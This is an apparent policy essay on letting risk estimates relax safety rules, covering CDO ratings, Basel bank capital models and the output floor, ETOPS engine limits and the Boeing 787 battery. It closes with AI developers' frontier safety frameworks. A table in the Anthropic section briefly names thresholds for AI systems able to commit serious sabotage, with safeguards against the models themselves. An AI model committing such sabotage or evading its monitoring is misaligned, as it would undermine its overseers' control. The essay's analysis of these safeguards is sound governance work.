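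Fideres' *Have Rating Agencies Got off Lightly in the U.S.?* compares predicted and actual defaults for CDOs issued in 2006 and backed by mortgage-type securities. An AAA rating from S&P implied an average chance of default below 0.01% over the security's lifetime, but 50% of the AAA securities defaulted, at least 5,000 times the predicted rate. Fideres is a consultancy and not the original source of the ratings data, but an independent count makes its figure plausible. IFR's *The road to credibility* cites Wachovia analyst David Preston, who found that 328 of the 730 American CDOs of this type issued from 2002 to 2007 (45%) had suffered an "event of default", as had 72% of those issued in the second half of 2006. Such an event can happen without a loss on the top slice, so these percentages should be higher than the AAA default rate.

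Like the three meltdowns at Fukushima, almost all of these defaults had one cause. But the estimate fails even if the housing crash counts as a single event. Such a crash might make half of the AAA securities default. For their overall chance of default to be below 0.01%, the chance of a crash during their lifetime would then have to be below 1 in 5,000.

Ratings for structured securities as a whole did much better. According to S&P figures cited by IFR, only 0.7% of those rated AAA had defaulted over 30 years. That count came soon after the crash, before some damaged securities had had time to default, but timing alone can't explain so large a difference. The worst failures were in a new product whose risk depended on the correlations that agencies knew least about.

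Some of the error also came from people overriding the models. Griffin and Tang compared one agency's model results with the ratings it gave and found that the agency often made the AAA slice larger than its model supported. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. People at NASA had also overridden a calculation, but the rating agency's calculation itself greatly understated the risk.

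High ratings also let banks hold less capital against these securities. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) cites the economist Viral Acharya's argument that this low requirement made mortgage-backed securities attractive to banks and so helped make them a danger to the whole financial system. Unlike a reactor, an investment can become riskier because analysts call it safe, if everyone then buys it for that reason.

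### Banks that set their own capital requirements

Under the first Basel agreement, of 1988, a bank had to hold €8 of capital for every €100 it lent to a company, however safe the company was. Critics pointed out that this encouraged risky lending, since risky borrowers paid more interest but their loans required no more capital. The second agreement, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks replace the fixed requirement with one based on their own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default within a year, so a lower estimate meant a lower requirement. Regulators had set the formula linking the two so that requirements would fall only slightly on average.

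Supervisors had to approve each model, and a bank had to show that it had used the model internally for three years. Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks studied by Behn and colleagues applied for approval, but those 45 accounted for about half of the loans.

The approvals took up to five years because supervisors examined the models one loan portfolio at a time. During that period, the capital requirement depended on a bank's own default estimates for some of its loans and was still fixed for others, but the bank reported estimates for both. Many companies also borrowed from two of these banks, one that had already switched the relevant portfolio and one that was still waiting. Both banks estimated the same company's chance of defaulting within a year, but only the first could reduce its capital requirement with a lower estimate.

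The estimates for the same company in the same year were 22% to 29% lower where they determined the capital requirement. At the median estimate, this reduced the requirement by about an eighth to a sixth.

The lower estimates were also less accurate. From 2008 to 2012, banks reported an average default probability of 1.8% for loans under the new rules, while the actual default rate was between 2.1% and 3.0% each year. An earlier working-paper version of the study put the shortfall at 0.5 to 1 percentage point. For loans still awaiting approval under the new rules, the average estimate was 2.6% and the actual rate was between 1.9% and 2.6%. The 2009 recession therefore cannot explain the difference, because the same banks' estimates for these loans were roughly correct or slightly cautious in the same years.

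Behn and colleagues also divided the loans under the new rules into four equal groups by reported default probability. The table shows how far the estimates fell below the actual default rates in each group, and how much capital the banks would have needed per €100 of unsecured lending if they had used the actual rates.

| Reported default probability | Actual rate divided by reported | Capital from reported estimates | Capital from actual default rates |
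|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | about 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Across all four groups, the missing capital came to €34.7 billion, or 76% of what the banks had to hold against the unsecured part of these loans. The group with the lowest estimates accounted for €24.4 billion of it.

Part of this pattern would appear even if every bank were honest. When estimates contain random errors, the lowest ones tend to be those that erred low, so the actual default rate will exceed them. By the same logic, the highest estimates should be too high, but here they were also too low, so chance cannot explain the whole pattern. Random error would still affect any rule that relaxes requirements for those with the lowest estimates, because the rule would select for estimates that understate the risk.

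Banks also underestimated risk more where they gained more from doing so. Capital requirements rise most steeply where estimated risk is low, so a bank saves the most capital by lowering an estimate that is already low, and the largest errors were in those estimates. Banks with little spare capital gave lower estimates than better-capitalised banks for the same company in the same year. Banks that earned more of their income from lending, and were therefore more affected by the requirements, also gave lower estimates. For the quarter of loans held by the best-capitalised banks, the estimates were not too low.

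The banks probably knew that some of these loans were riskier than they reported. They charged an average of 8.8% interest on loans under the new rules and 7.9% on the others, even though they reported lower default probabilities for the loans under the new rules. Behn and colleagues could calculate interest rates for only a small part of their sample, but the difference persisted when they compared loans made to the same company.

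Behn and colleagues favour an explanation other than fraud. The underestimation was concentrated in new loans, and banks did not lower their estimates for existing customers when a portfolio switched to the new rules. By 2010, estimates for loans granted in the year after the reform fell short of actual defaults by about 1 percentage point more than estimates for loans granted in the year before it. One possible reason is that loan officers had less incentive to record unfavourable judgements about a borrower, such as doubts about its managers. A supervisor could have approved a sound model and later found it unchanged, even though the information banks fed into it had got worse.

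Supervisors approved the more reliable models first, so the estimates under the new rules should have been better than the others. The approved models were better at distinguishing borrowers who later defaulted from those who did not, but they underestimated how many would default.

This is the most direct evidence so far that letting estimates relax a requirement can distort those estimates. The study compares relaxed requirements with fixed ones at the same banks, which nobody has done for American reactors. Behn and colleagues also cite three studies that reached similar results in other settings. Their data cover one country, five years and corporate loans of at least €1.5 million. They measured missing capital, not bank failures, and did not weigh the missing capital against the benefits of extra credit. Banks that adopted the models increased their lending by about 9% relative to the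 others. As regulators had intended, the increase went especially to companies the banks reported as safe, but these were also the loans whose risk the banks understated the most.

### The leverage ratio and the output floor

Closer supervision recovered some of the missing capital. *Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026) describes the European Central Bank's 2016–2021 review of bank models, which produced more than 5,000 findings and raised risk-weighted assets by about 12% for the models under review. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets by multiplying each asset by a percentage that reflects its risk, and its capital requirement is a share of the total. Large differences between banks remained after the review.

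Some of those differences are legitimate, because banks lend to different people. To control for this, the Basel Committee had earlier asked 32 large banks to assess the same hypothetical loans. Based on their answers, 22 banks would have been within one percentage point of a benchmark capital ratio of 10%, and some of the others as much as two points away. In a separate study of real mortgage portfolios, the average risk weight ranged from 5% at one bank to 80% at another.

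After the crisis, regulators added two limits that a bank cannot escape by lowering its estimates. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets without weighting them for risk, and the Basel minimum is 3%. Suppose a bank has €1,000 of assets and its models give them an average risk weight of 20%. Its risk-weighted assets are €200, and at 8% it needs €16 of capital. The leverage ratio requires €30, so the bank must hold €30 even if its models reduce the weights further. (This ignores differences in the kinds of capital that count.)

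The leverage ratio is crude because it treats a government bond the same as a loan to a failing shop. The output floor, which the Basel Committee agreed on in 2017, takes some account of risk. It requires a bank to calculate its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its approved models and once with standard weights set by regulators. The bank must use the model figure or 72.5% of the standard figure, whichever is higher.

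Arnal and Lannoo work through a Basel Committee example in which a bank's models give risk-weighted assets of 76 and the standard method gives 140. The floor is 72.5% of the standard figure, so the bank must use 101.5 instead of 76. With an 8% requirement, it needs 8.12 in capital rather than 6.08.

| Method | Risk-weighted assets | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's own models | 76 | 6.08 |
| With the output floor | 101.5 | 8.12 |
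| Standard method alone | 140 | 11.20 |

Estimates can therefore save a bank at most 27.5% of the standard requirement, however optimistic they are. Once a bank has reached the floor, it also has no reason to lower its estimates further. (A comparable floor could limit how far a risk estimate may loosen AI safeguards.)

The German figures give a rough idea of how much difference the floor could have made. The standard requirement for a corporate loan was €8 per €100, so a floor applied to each loan would have been €5.80. For the loans with the lowest estimates, it would have raised capital from €1.90 to €5.80, close to the €6.10 that actual defaults implied. In the next group it would have closed about half the gap, and in the two riskiest groups it would have changed nothing. The real floor applies to a bank's total, so high requirements on some loans can offset low ones on others.

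*Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks*, a risk.net article based on Basel Committee data, reports that the floor would determine the capital requirements of about a quarter of banks by 2028, up from 6% at the end of 2021.

### The output floor in 2026

The European Union is phasing in the floor, which started at 50% in 2025, stands at 55% in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030. Arnal and Lannoo report that the European Commission consulted in 2026 on whether to change the floor, including by lowering it. The European Banking Federation mainly wants a more risk-sensitive floor, but also a lower one. The ECB's supervisors have warned governments against cutting capital requirements to make banks more competitive.

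A temporary European exception lets banks' own estimates affect the floor again. Until the end of 2032, some companies without a credit rating receive a standard weight of 65% instead of 100% if the bank puts their chance of default at 0.5% or less. This lowers the floor on such a loan from €5.80 to about €3.80 per €100. In the German data, half of the loans had reported default probabilities below 0.4%, but those loans defaulted at an average rate above 0.5%. The exception therefore gives banks a lower floor for low estimates, the range in which their estimates were least reliable.

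In January 2026 the United Kingdom published its final rules, which take effect on 1 January 2027. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS1/26* (2026), the regulator had delayed them because it was unsure when other countries would act and was concerned about competitiveness. The British floor will reach its full level in 2030, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2025).

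In March 2026, American regulators proposed that the largest banks use standard weights instead of their own models to set capital for loans and for operational losses, such as those from fraud and system failures. A general output floor would then have little left to limit. For lending, the proposal goes beyond a one-way rule, because the banks' estimates could not raise the requirement or lower it. Reuters reported on 1 December that the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, expected a vote on the final rules by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*).

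The proposal keeps models for trading losses. Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework* notes that it rejects the output floor for these models. Arnal and Lannoo add that, with a supervisor's approval, a bank could in some cases use the standard measure when it is lower than the model's result. The bank's own estimate could therefore reduce its requirement but would not always increase it, which is the reverse of a one-way rule.

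### Do floors penalise safe lending?

Some banks make safer loans than the standard weights assume, and a floor requires them to hold capital against risk they don't have. Suppose a bank lends only to homeowners with large deposits. An accurate model gives its mortgages a weight of 15%, while the standard weight is 35%. The floor raises the effective weight to about 25%, which increases the capital required for each €100 of lending from €1.20 to €2.03. The bank must then charge its customers more, accept a lower return or make fewer such loans.

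A floor can also encourage a bank to take more risk. Loans to two companies might both have a standard requirement of €8 of capital per €100 lent, while an accurate model would require €2 for one and €7 for the other. If the bank's total modelled requirement is below the floor, it must hold €5.80 for either loan, so it can replace the safer loan with the riskier one and earn more interest without needing more capital. This remains true until the modelled total reaches the floor. Critics had made the same complaint about the fixed capital charges of 1988, and the leverage ratio creates an even stronger incentive because it ignores risk altogether.

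Arnal and Lannoo reply that the extra capital European banks need under the full Basel rules is small in total, and that there is no evidence that capital requirements have held back lending in the euro area. This is a good answer to the claim that floors restrict credit, but it doesn't show that banks at the floor will avoid swapping safe loans for risky ones. The German study weakens that second objection, because much of the lending that got low capital requirements under the models was riskier than the banks reported. A floor reduces the reward for understating risk as well as the reward for safe lending.

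GlobalCapital's opinion article *Basel isn't trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone*, published while the committee was still debating the floor, further objects that supervisors can already reject models they don't believe, and that they learn about a bank by examining its models. If a floor leaves little to gain from a good model, a bank may stop paying to maintain one. The German data give some reason to doubt that estimates would then get worse, because the banks estimated defaults more accurately when the estimates did not affect their capital requirements. But those banks were still trying to get their models approved, which gave them a reason to be accurate that American banks would lose under the new rules.

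## Airliners: a relaxation that held and a battery estimate that failed

A German bank could lower its capital requirement by reporting a lower estimate, even if no fewer of its borrowers later defaulted. Airlines that want to fly twin-engine airliners far from any airport instead need a low count of engines that have shut down in flight. American regulators have loosened their limit on such flights in stages since the 1970s, and the flights have a good safety record. Boeing, however, clearly underestimated the risk from the battery in its 787. It estimated that the battery would vent gas or smoke about once in 10 million flight-hours, but this happened twice before the fleet had flown 52,000 hours.

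### From 60 minutes to 180 and beyond

A twin-engine airliner that loses one engine can fly on the other, but its crew must divert to the nearest suitable airport. The longer the diversion, the more time the second engine has to fail. The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) traces the agency's limit on diversions to 1936, when airlines had to show that planes with two piston engines would pass a usable airfield at least every 100 miles. A 1953 rule kept airliners with two or three engines within 60 minutes of an airport, at the speed they could fly with one engine out. Regulators exempted three-engine planes in 1964.

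The rule allowed exceptions, and the FAA granted the first in 1977, for diversions of up to 75 minutes in the Caribbean. Airlines then wanted to fly twin-engine planes across the Atlantic. In 1985 the FAA set out how airlines could qualify for 120 minutes, and in 1988 it raised the maximum to 180. In 2000 it allowed 207 minutes in the North Pacific for flights that could not use the normal airports within 180 minutes. A 2007 rule permitted even longer diversions in some parts of the world.

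The first of these large steps relied less on measurement than the later ones. In its proposal for the 2007 rule, *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003), the FAA acknowledges that from 1985 to 1989 it approved aircraft without a defined standard of engine reliability. Its engineers reviewed each engine type's in-service problems and required a fix for every one. The FAA introduced a numerical standard with the 180-minute limit at the end of 1988. It used the shutdown rate, the number of in-flight shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, averaged over the past twelve months.

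The final rule, *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), describes the other conditions. A combination of aircraft and engine normally needs 250,000 engine-hours of service before the FAA will judge it on its record. Over that many hours, engines that just meet the 180-minute standard of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours will shut down five times on average. If their true rate were 0.05, they would average 12 or 13 shutdowns and have only about a 1.5% chance of five or fewer. The airline must also gain experience, usually a year with the aircraft before it may fly 120 minutes from an airport and another year at 120 before it may fly 180. FAA regulations still included the 250,000 hours and the same shutdown rates in September 2026.

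Engines fail over land as well as over oceans, and the shutdown rate covers the whole world fleet on every kind of route. Airlines could therefore use flights that stayed close to an airport to measure most of what they needed to know about a 180-minute diversion.

### The chance of losing both engines

Suppose each engine shuts down once in 50,000 hours, the rate set by the 180-minute standard. The chance that one of the two shuts down in a given hour of flight is 1 in 25,000. The other must then keep running for up to three hours, and its chance of failing in that time is about 1 in 17,000. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is the product of these, about 1 in 420 million per flight-hour. The general formula is 2*r*²*D*, where *r* is the shutdown rate per hour and *D* is the length of the diversion in hours.

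| Longest diversion | Required shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance of losing both engines independently, per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes (1985) | none at first, later 0.05 | 1 in 100 million, at 0.05 |
| 180 minutes (1988) | 0.02 | 1 in 420 million |
| 207 minutes (2000) | 0.02 | 1 in 360 million |
| 330 minutes (under the 2007 rule) | 0.01 | 1 in 910 million |

These figures overstate the independent risk because they are calculated as if the aircraft were always as far from an airport as its approval allows. They also show why the FAA could allow longer diversions without accepting more of this risk. The risk is proportional to the diversion time and to the square of the shutdown rate, so an aircraft whose engines fail half as often can fly four times as far from an airport at the same risk.

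The FAA made the same argument in 2003 with an index that multiplies the length of the route by the average distance to an airport and by the square of the engine shutdown rate. A 5,500-mile route that averages 800 miles from an airport scores 1,760 at a rate of 0.02. If the rate is halved to 0.01, the average distance can rise to 3,200 miles for the same score. At that rate a typical airliner has two engine shutdowns in its life, and the FAA thought it unreasonable to expect both on one flight unless they had a common cause.

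### What the calculation leaves out

The FAA stated in 2003 that the biggest threat to long flights was the loss of several engines to one cause, a chain of failures or a lack of fuel, rather than to independent failures. An Eastern Air Lines L-1011 nearly lost all three engines because mechanics had installed the same part wrongly in each. A Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash over Alaska, which severely damaged all four of its engines.

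Twin-engine airliners have also lost both engines. In 1983 an Air Canada 767 ran out of fuel because ground staff had loaded too little, and in 2001 an Air Transat A330 ran out over the Atlantic because of a leak that its crew had not recognised. Both glided to a safe landing, which the FAA called "extremely lucky".

The 2001 case gives a rough idea of how much risk the calculation omits. Worldwide, extended twin-engine flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004. If the number grew steadily and flights averaged eight hours, they totalled nearly 30 million flight-hours. At 1 in 420 million per hour, independent failures would be expected to stop both engines about 0.07 times in that period, but a fuel leak stopped both engines once. Treating the independent risk as the total would have understated the risk by a factor of roughly fourteen, though this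 factor is very uncertain because it rests on a single event.

The FAA avoided that mistake by handling shared causes through fixed requirements that applied however low the shutdown rate was. The same person may not service both engines at the same time. The aircraft needs at least three independent electrical generators, and its cargo fire suppression must last for the longest permitted diversion plus 15 minutes. Airlines must plan enough fuel for a low-altitude diversion after a loss of cabin pressure and check the weather at airports along the way. The 2007 rule also required an alarm that warns the crew while there is still enough fuel to divert, but it exempted existing twin-engine designs approved for 180 minutes or less.

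Studying these dangers also exposed a gap in the old rule, which had focused mainly on the number of engines. Airliners with three or four engines had to carry oxygen for a loss of cabin pressure but did not have to carry fuel for the diversion afterward. Boeing found that a modern four-engine aircraft on a 16-hour flight could reach neither its origin nor its destination if it lost pressure between about 7 and 12 hours after take-off. Of 73 losses of cabin pressure at cruising height on Boeing aircraft between 1980 and 2000, 33 were on planes with more than two engines. The FAA responded by extending much of the fuel and diversion planning required of twin-engine aircraft to passenger aircraft with three or four engines on remote routes.

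### The record, and what happens when engines get worse

Before 1985, the FAA considered 0.02 the best shutdown rate the industry could achieve. By 2007 the rate was 0.01 or lower. The FAA gives much of the credit to its requirements for extended flights, which gave manufacturers a reason to trace and fix every cause of a shutdown. Engines on larger aircraft improved as well. The FAA regards that as a side benefit of the programme, but it could also mean that engines would have improved anyway.

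Airlines were rewarded for having fewer engine shutdowns, which are harder to understate than a borrower's chance of default. Airlines still argued about what to count, and many of the comments on the 2003 proposal were requests to narrow the definition of a shutdown or soften the consequences of a high rate. The FAA agreed not to count an engine that goes out and relights automatically. It also kept its practice of not counting an engine that keeps running but no longer gives the thrust the crew needs, which is a lenient way to measure reliability.

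An approval does not lapse automatically when the shutdown rate rises, because an airline with a small fleet can exceed the limit by chance. Ten twin-engine planes each flying ten hours a day accumulate 73,000 engine-hours a year, so a single shutdown puts the airline's rate at 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours. Even if its engines were exactly as reliable as a limit of 0.01 requires, the airline would have about a 52% chance of exceeding the limit in any year. The FAA therefore promised not to revoke an airline's approval solely because of a high rate. The airline must investigate every shutdown and report what it is doing to prevent more. If shutdowns continue and the FAA finds a systemic problem, it may shorten the permitted diversion or withdraw the approval.

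FAA regulations also require manufacturers to issue whatever service instructions are needed to keep the world fleet at or below the limit. If a design turns out to be unsafe, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive that imposes restrictions on every American operator.

It did so in April 2018 for Boeing 787s with certain Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines. Rolls-Royce had found that some compressor blades vibrate at high thrust, which can crack them (directive in the Federal Register, 2018). When one engine shuts down, the crew normally runs the other at high thrust for the rest of the diversion. The first failure therefore makes the second more likely, so the formula above no longer holds.

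In an invented example, after one engine fails, the other is 50 times more likely to fail at diversion thrust than in normal cruise. With a 330-minute approval, the chance of losing both engines would rise from 1 in 910 million to about 1 in 18 million per flight-hour. The measured shutdown rate would hardly change, because engines seldom run that hard for that long. A danger that appears only during a diversion may therefore not show up in years of ordinary flights.

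AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018) reports that the FAA cut the limit for some 787s with Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines from 330 minutes to 140. The affected engines powered about a quarter of all 787s. The FAA issued the order without waiting for public comment. A revision nine days later gave operators four days to change their flight manuals and barred some versions of the engine from extended flights. The following January, *Airworthiness Directive 2019-01-01* (2019) limited extended flights for 787-8s with additional versions of the engine. The FAA had acted on cracked blades, several engine failures and the manufacturer's analysis, before any aircraft had lost both engines to the fault.

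### The 787's battery

In 2004 Boeing told the FAA that it planned to use lithium-ion batteries in the 787, which was expected to be the first large airliner with permanently installed, rechargeable lithium-ion batteries. The FAA's rules did not adequately cover the ways these batteries can fail, so in 2007 the agency set nine special conditions. One required the batteries to stay at safe temperatures even if the charger or monitoring system failed, unless Boeing showed such a failure to be extremely remote. Another required a design that prevents thermal runaway, a self-sustaining rise in temperature or pressure. The other seven covered toxic gas, flammable fluids, corrosive leaks, heat damage, charging, low-charge warnings and maintenance.

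In *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed Boeing's analysis. Boeing classed a battery fire as catastrophic, allowed at most once in a billion flight-hours, and venting without fire as hazardous, allowed at most once in 10 million. It concluded that only overcharging could start a fire, and added protections against overcharging. It accepted that a short circuit inside one of the battery's eight cells could make that cell vent, but assumed that the failure would not spread to the other cells.

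Boeing's estimate for venting, about one in 10 million flight-hours, came from the service record of some 14,000 industrial cells. GS Yuasa, the Japanese company that made the 787's battery, had built them to a similar design, and none had failed. The sample may have been large enough. If 14,000 cells ran continuously for two years without a failure, that would show with 95% confidence that a battery of eight such cells vents no more than once in 10 million hours. This bound applies to the 787 only if cells fail as rarely in an airliner as in industrial use.

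The assumption that a failure would not spread depended on a single bench test. In November 2006 GS Yuasa drove a steel nail into one cell of a prototype battery. The cell gave off smoke, and its neighbours warmed up but did not vent. The same month, another development battery went into thermal runaway while charging and started a fire at a supplier's building. Investigators suspected an internal short circuit, followed by the overcharging of at least one other cell.

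On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. Nine days later, a battery vented on an All Nippon Airways 787, which made an emergency landing in Japan. The fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of two or more ventings by then would have been about 1 in 74,000. The observed rate was nearly 400 times the estimate, though with only two events, Boeing could plausibly have underestimated the true rate by a factor of 70 to 1,200. Early trouble alone would not explain why the failure spread from cell to cell, although new launch vehicles also fail most often early on.

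### What the investigators found missing

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that a short circuit would stay within one cell, but it did not state or justify that assumption, or consider what would happen if it were wrong. Neither the engineers at Boeing who were authorised to act for the FAA nor the FAA's own staff noticed the gap when they reviewed the assessment. The FAA therefore never required a test of thermal runaway, although one of its special conditions specifically addressed that hazard.

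The nail test had been too gentle to support the assumption. GS Yuasa ran it at a normal flight temperature rather than the battery's maximum of 158°F, and without the electrical grounding the battery has in the aircraft. When the NTSB repeated the test at 158°F, the failure spread to every cell. Japanese investigators tested three batteries, and the failure spread in the two that were grounded, even at 86°F. Further tests showed that the cells began to heat themselves at 144°F, below the maximum operating temperature Boeing allowed.

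The NTSB accepted that GS Yuasa had estimated the failure rate in the industry's normal way, but objected that nobody had documented a comparison of how the two kinds of cell were used. For example, only the aircraft's cells go through repeated changes of altitude. Boeing was working from draft FAA guidance that called for extra caution wherever a critical assumption could not be fully justified. The NTSB thought Boeing should have analysed a failure spreading between cells, and would then probably have had to test for one or design the battery to survive it.

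The FAA grounded American 787s on 16 January, and other countries did the same. Boeing added insulation between the cells and put the battery in a sealed steel enclosure with a duct that carries smoke out of the aircraft. The FAA approved the changes in April. French investigators noted that nobody had found the cause of the original short circuit. But the new enclosure protects the aircraft even if another battery burns, so the aircraft's safety depends much less on an estimate of how often batteries will burn.

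### How far the contrast goes

The engine data came from the aircraft that would make the longer flights, and the FAA could look for mistakes after each extension before allowing the next. Boeing's venting estimate came from different equipment in a different setting, and it applied to the whole fleet from the first delivery. The extended flights also kept many protections that did not depend on the shutdown rate, whereas the original battery had no enclosure to protect the aircraft if the estimate was wrong.

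The two cases differ less clearly in how reversible they were. Regulators grounded the 787 within nine days of the first incident, and the worst injury at Boston was a firefighter's minor burn. A double engine failure in mid-ocean could have killed everyone aboard before the FAA shortened any limit. The extended flights were reversible in the sense that trouble usually showed up first as cracked blades or shutdowns of a single engine, which gave the FAA time to act.

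In the battery case, the FAA had added requirements for a new technology, and Boeing used its analysis to argue that it met them, so this was also not an estimate-based relaxation. A one-way rule would still have allowed that argument, because it restricts only the removal of requirements, and Boeing was offering evidence that it had met them.

Aviation's success rests only partly on long service records. For the Boeing 777, the FAA introduced a way to approve extended flights before an aircraft had any service history, and it made this a permanent option in 2007. The manufacturer must show that the new aircraft is free of the design flaws that caused shutdowns and diversions on earlier ones, pass demanding ground and flight tests, and report and correct problems as they appear. Like the battery's approval, this relaxation relied on analysis and testing, but engineers could compile the list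 of flaws from decades of jet engine failures, whereas they had no such list for large lithium-ion batteries in airliners.

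## How present AI rules combine thresholds and risk estimates

AI developers' safety frameworks describe capability thresholds in words and call for an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. They give no number comparable to the maximum engine shutdown rate, known in advance, that an airline must stay below before it may fly 180 minutes from an airport. Most are vague about what happens when a model has crossed a threshold but the estimated risk is low. The developers wrote most of these rules themselves and can change them.

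### Deriving a threshold from a risk tolerance

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed in 2024 that developers use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, and base release decisions mainly on those thresholds. A developer would first choose how much risk to tolerate, then set the threshold at the level of capability it estimates would push the risk above that limit.

In the invented bioweapons case, the tolerance was 1 in 10,000 per year. Apart from the chance of producing a working agent, the analysts' numbers were 2, 0.1 and 0.01, which multiply to 0.002. The risk therefore reaches the tolerance when the model gives an attacker a 1 in 20 chance of producing a working agent (0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001). The developer would set its threshold at that level of help, and testers would only have to check whether a new model provides it.

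Under this method the developer guesses the number of attackers before it has a model to sell, so it has less reason to guess low. The guess can still be wrong. If there are actually ten attempts a year, the threshold should have been a 1 in 100 chance, and a model just below the 1 in 20 level would be released with ordinary safeguards at almost five times the tolerated risk. Nobody would notice the error from the threshold alone, because it describes an ability and doesn't state the assumed number of attempts.

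Touzet and colleagues later proposed a larger role for estimates. In one arrangement they sketch, developers repeatedly model the risk and regulators compare the results with a preset tolerance, while deterministic guarantees cover outcomes that nobody would accept. Developers have mostly moved towards safety cases instead, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case may include a risk estimate but doesn't need one.

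### What Anthropic has fixed and what it has left to argument

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic's early versions listed the safeguards that each level of capability would require, and the company committed to pausing if it could not put them in place in time. A footnote let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection.

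In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. It argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace. It also stopped listing specific controls for future models, which it had come to consider "overly rigid". Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, took effect in July. For each threshold, it separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

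| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help with known types of chemical or biological weapon for people with basic technical training | Keep its existing "ASL-3" protections or stronger ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe |
| Replacing scarce experts in developing novel weapons | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security against theft by states |
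| AI systems with enough access and ability to commit serious sabotage | Report on their abilities, behaviour, monitoring and risk | A strong argument that they will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating AI research, or doubling the pace of progress | Security research, logging of critical development work, alignment tests and better testing of safeguards | A strong argument covering states, malicious employees and the models themselves |

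The safeguards in the first row remain fixed. They include classifiers (separate AI systems that block dangerous exchanges), access controls, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic may change the details but promises to "maintain equally or more robust measures over time". If the invented developer had adopted this policy, its estimate of 1 in 50,000 would not have entitled it to lighter filters. The policy has no procedure for granting a request for them, so the developer would have had to amend the policy or argue that the lighter filters were equally robust.

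Elsewhere in the policy, much more depends on Anthropic's assessment of the risk. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report that assesses the risk remaining after its safeguards and discusses whether it has crossed each threshold. The report must also explain whether and why Anthropic believes the risks "are justified by corresponding benefits". The policy sets no risk tolerance, so if analysts put some danger at 1 in 1,000 per year, nothing in the policy would automatically oblige Anthropic to add a safeguard. The fixed protections resemble the part of a one-way rule that stops estimates from removing requirements, but the policy lacks the part that adds requirements when an estimate is high.

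Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. Both must approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic adds relatively little to the danger that other developers' systems already pose. This approval is a useful check, but the policy doesn't require it for an estimate that the absolute risk is low.

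A missing safety argument can still stop development, but only if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though it may end the delay earlier if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors can make such arguments and its own risk reduction falls short of theirs.

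Permanent safeguards also make it less important to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic explains in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that it may analyse a threshold in less detail where it already has the safeguards needed to keep the risk low. This saves effort while the safeguards are in place, but if someone later proposes removing them, the company may have no careful finding on whether the model needs them.

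### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European code

The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to two levels of capability, High and Critical. Before OpenAI deploys a model with High capability, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the Critical level, safeguards are also required during development.

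Crossing a threshold therefore triggers a duty whose strictness depends on a judgement of risk. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group considers how the harm could happen, how well the safeguards would prevent it and how much risk other companies' models already create. It then advises the company's leadership, which decides. Under these rules, the invented developer could argue that its ordinary refusals were already sufficient and cite its risk estimate of 1 in 50,000 as evidence. The framework doesn't forbid that argument or specify how low the estimate must be for it to succeed.

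OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It commits to announcing any such change and to checking first that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 statement, the company introduced safety cases and a review at each step as a model moves from research to staff use to public release. These reviews give the company more chances to catch a mistake, but the company still needs a standard for deciding which safety cases are good enough.

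Google DeepMind calls its equivalent thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under the September 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one needs a safety case before public launch, showing that the company has reduced the risks to a manageable level. The company's own governance bodies judge whether it has. As at OpenAI, reaching the threshold triggers the requirement for an argument, which then determines which safeguards are enough. Google DeepMind also sets alerts in its tests that are meant to go off before a model reaches a critical level, which leaves some margin for error in judging whether the model has reached it.

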